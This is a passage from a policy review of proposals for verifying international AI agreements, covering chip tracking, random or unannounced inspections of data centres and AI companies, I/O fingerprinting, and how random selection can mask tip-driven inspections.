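Much of the work on verifying AI agreements is about computer chips and data centres, because they are easier to count than the abilities of AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes a framework that the IAEA uses and adapts it to large-scale AI development and use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers ways to track specialised chips but leaves aside legal and sovereignty problems.

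Several proposals include an element of chance or surprise:

| Proposal | What would be random or unannounced | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) | Requests to buyers to send chips back at short notice | To check where exported chips are |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) | The chips or racks that inspectors examine in a data centre | To detect tampering with monitoring equipment without exposing trade secrets |
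| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) | Some inspections of data centres, chip factories and stores | To verify compliance directly |
| Charnock and colleagues | The dates of spot checks at AI companies | To see normal working conditions |

The nuclear and chemical inspectorates use random selection for similar reasons. Charnock and colleagues expect companies to resist unannounced visits because the companies would need time to vet the visitors, prepare devices and free up staff. They also suggest testing a random sample of the environments in which a company trains its models. This would protect the company, which would worry more about losing the whole collection than a few pieces of it.

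*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections as possible now, but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework for auditing AI companies. The framework's designers say its strictest level, which includes short-notice inspections, is not yet feasible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. With such access, evaluators might run a battery of tests themselves on a machine they have examined, in a room where the host can't watch the screen.

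*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), one of the hardware proposals, has a verifier record a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The verifier can later ask the operator to show that the work it declared matches the record. This would suit an inspection prompted by a tip rather well, although the paper doesn't mention that use.

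If a verifier with a tip about one night in May asks about that night alone, it gives the tip away. If it always asks about a quarter of all nights, chosen at random, and adds that one, the selection ratio is 4, and an operator who saw a 5 per cent chance of a tip about that night would raise it to 17 per cent when the night was chosen. The operator would have to keep its files and use computer time on the other nights, but nobody would have to travel. Because the records last, a tip could still be useful if it arrived weeks later, whereas with the mailbox at a fuel plant it would be too late once a cylinder had left.
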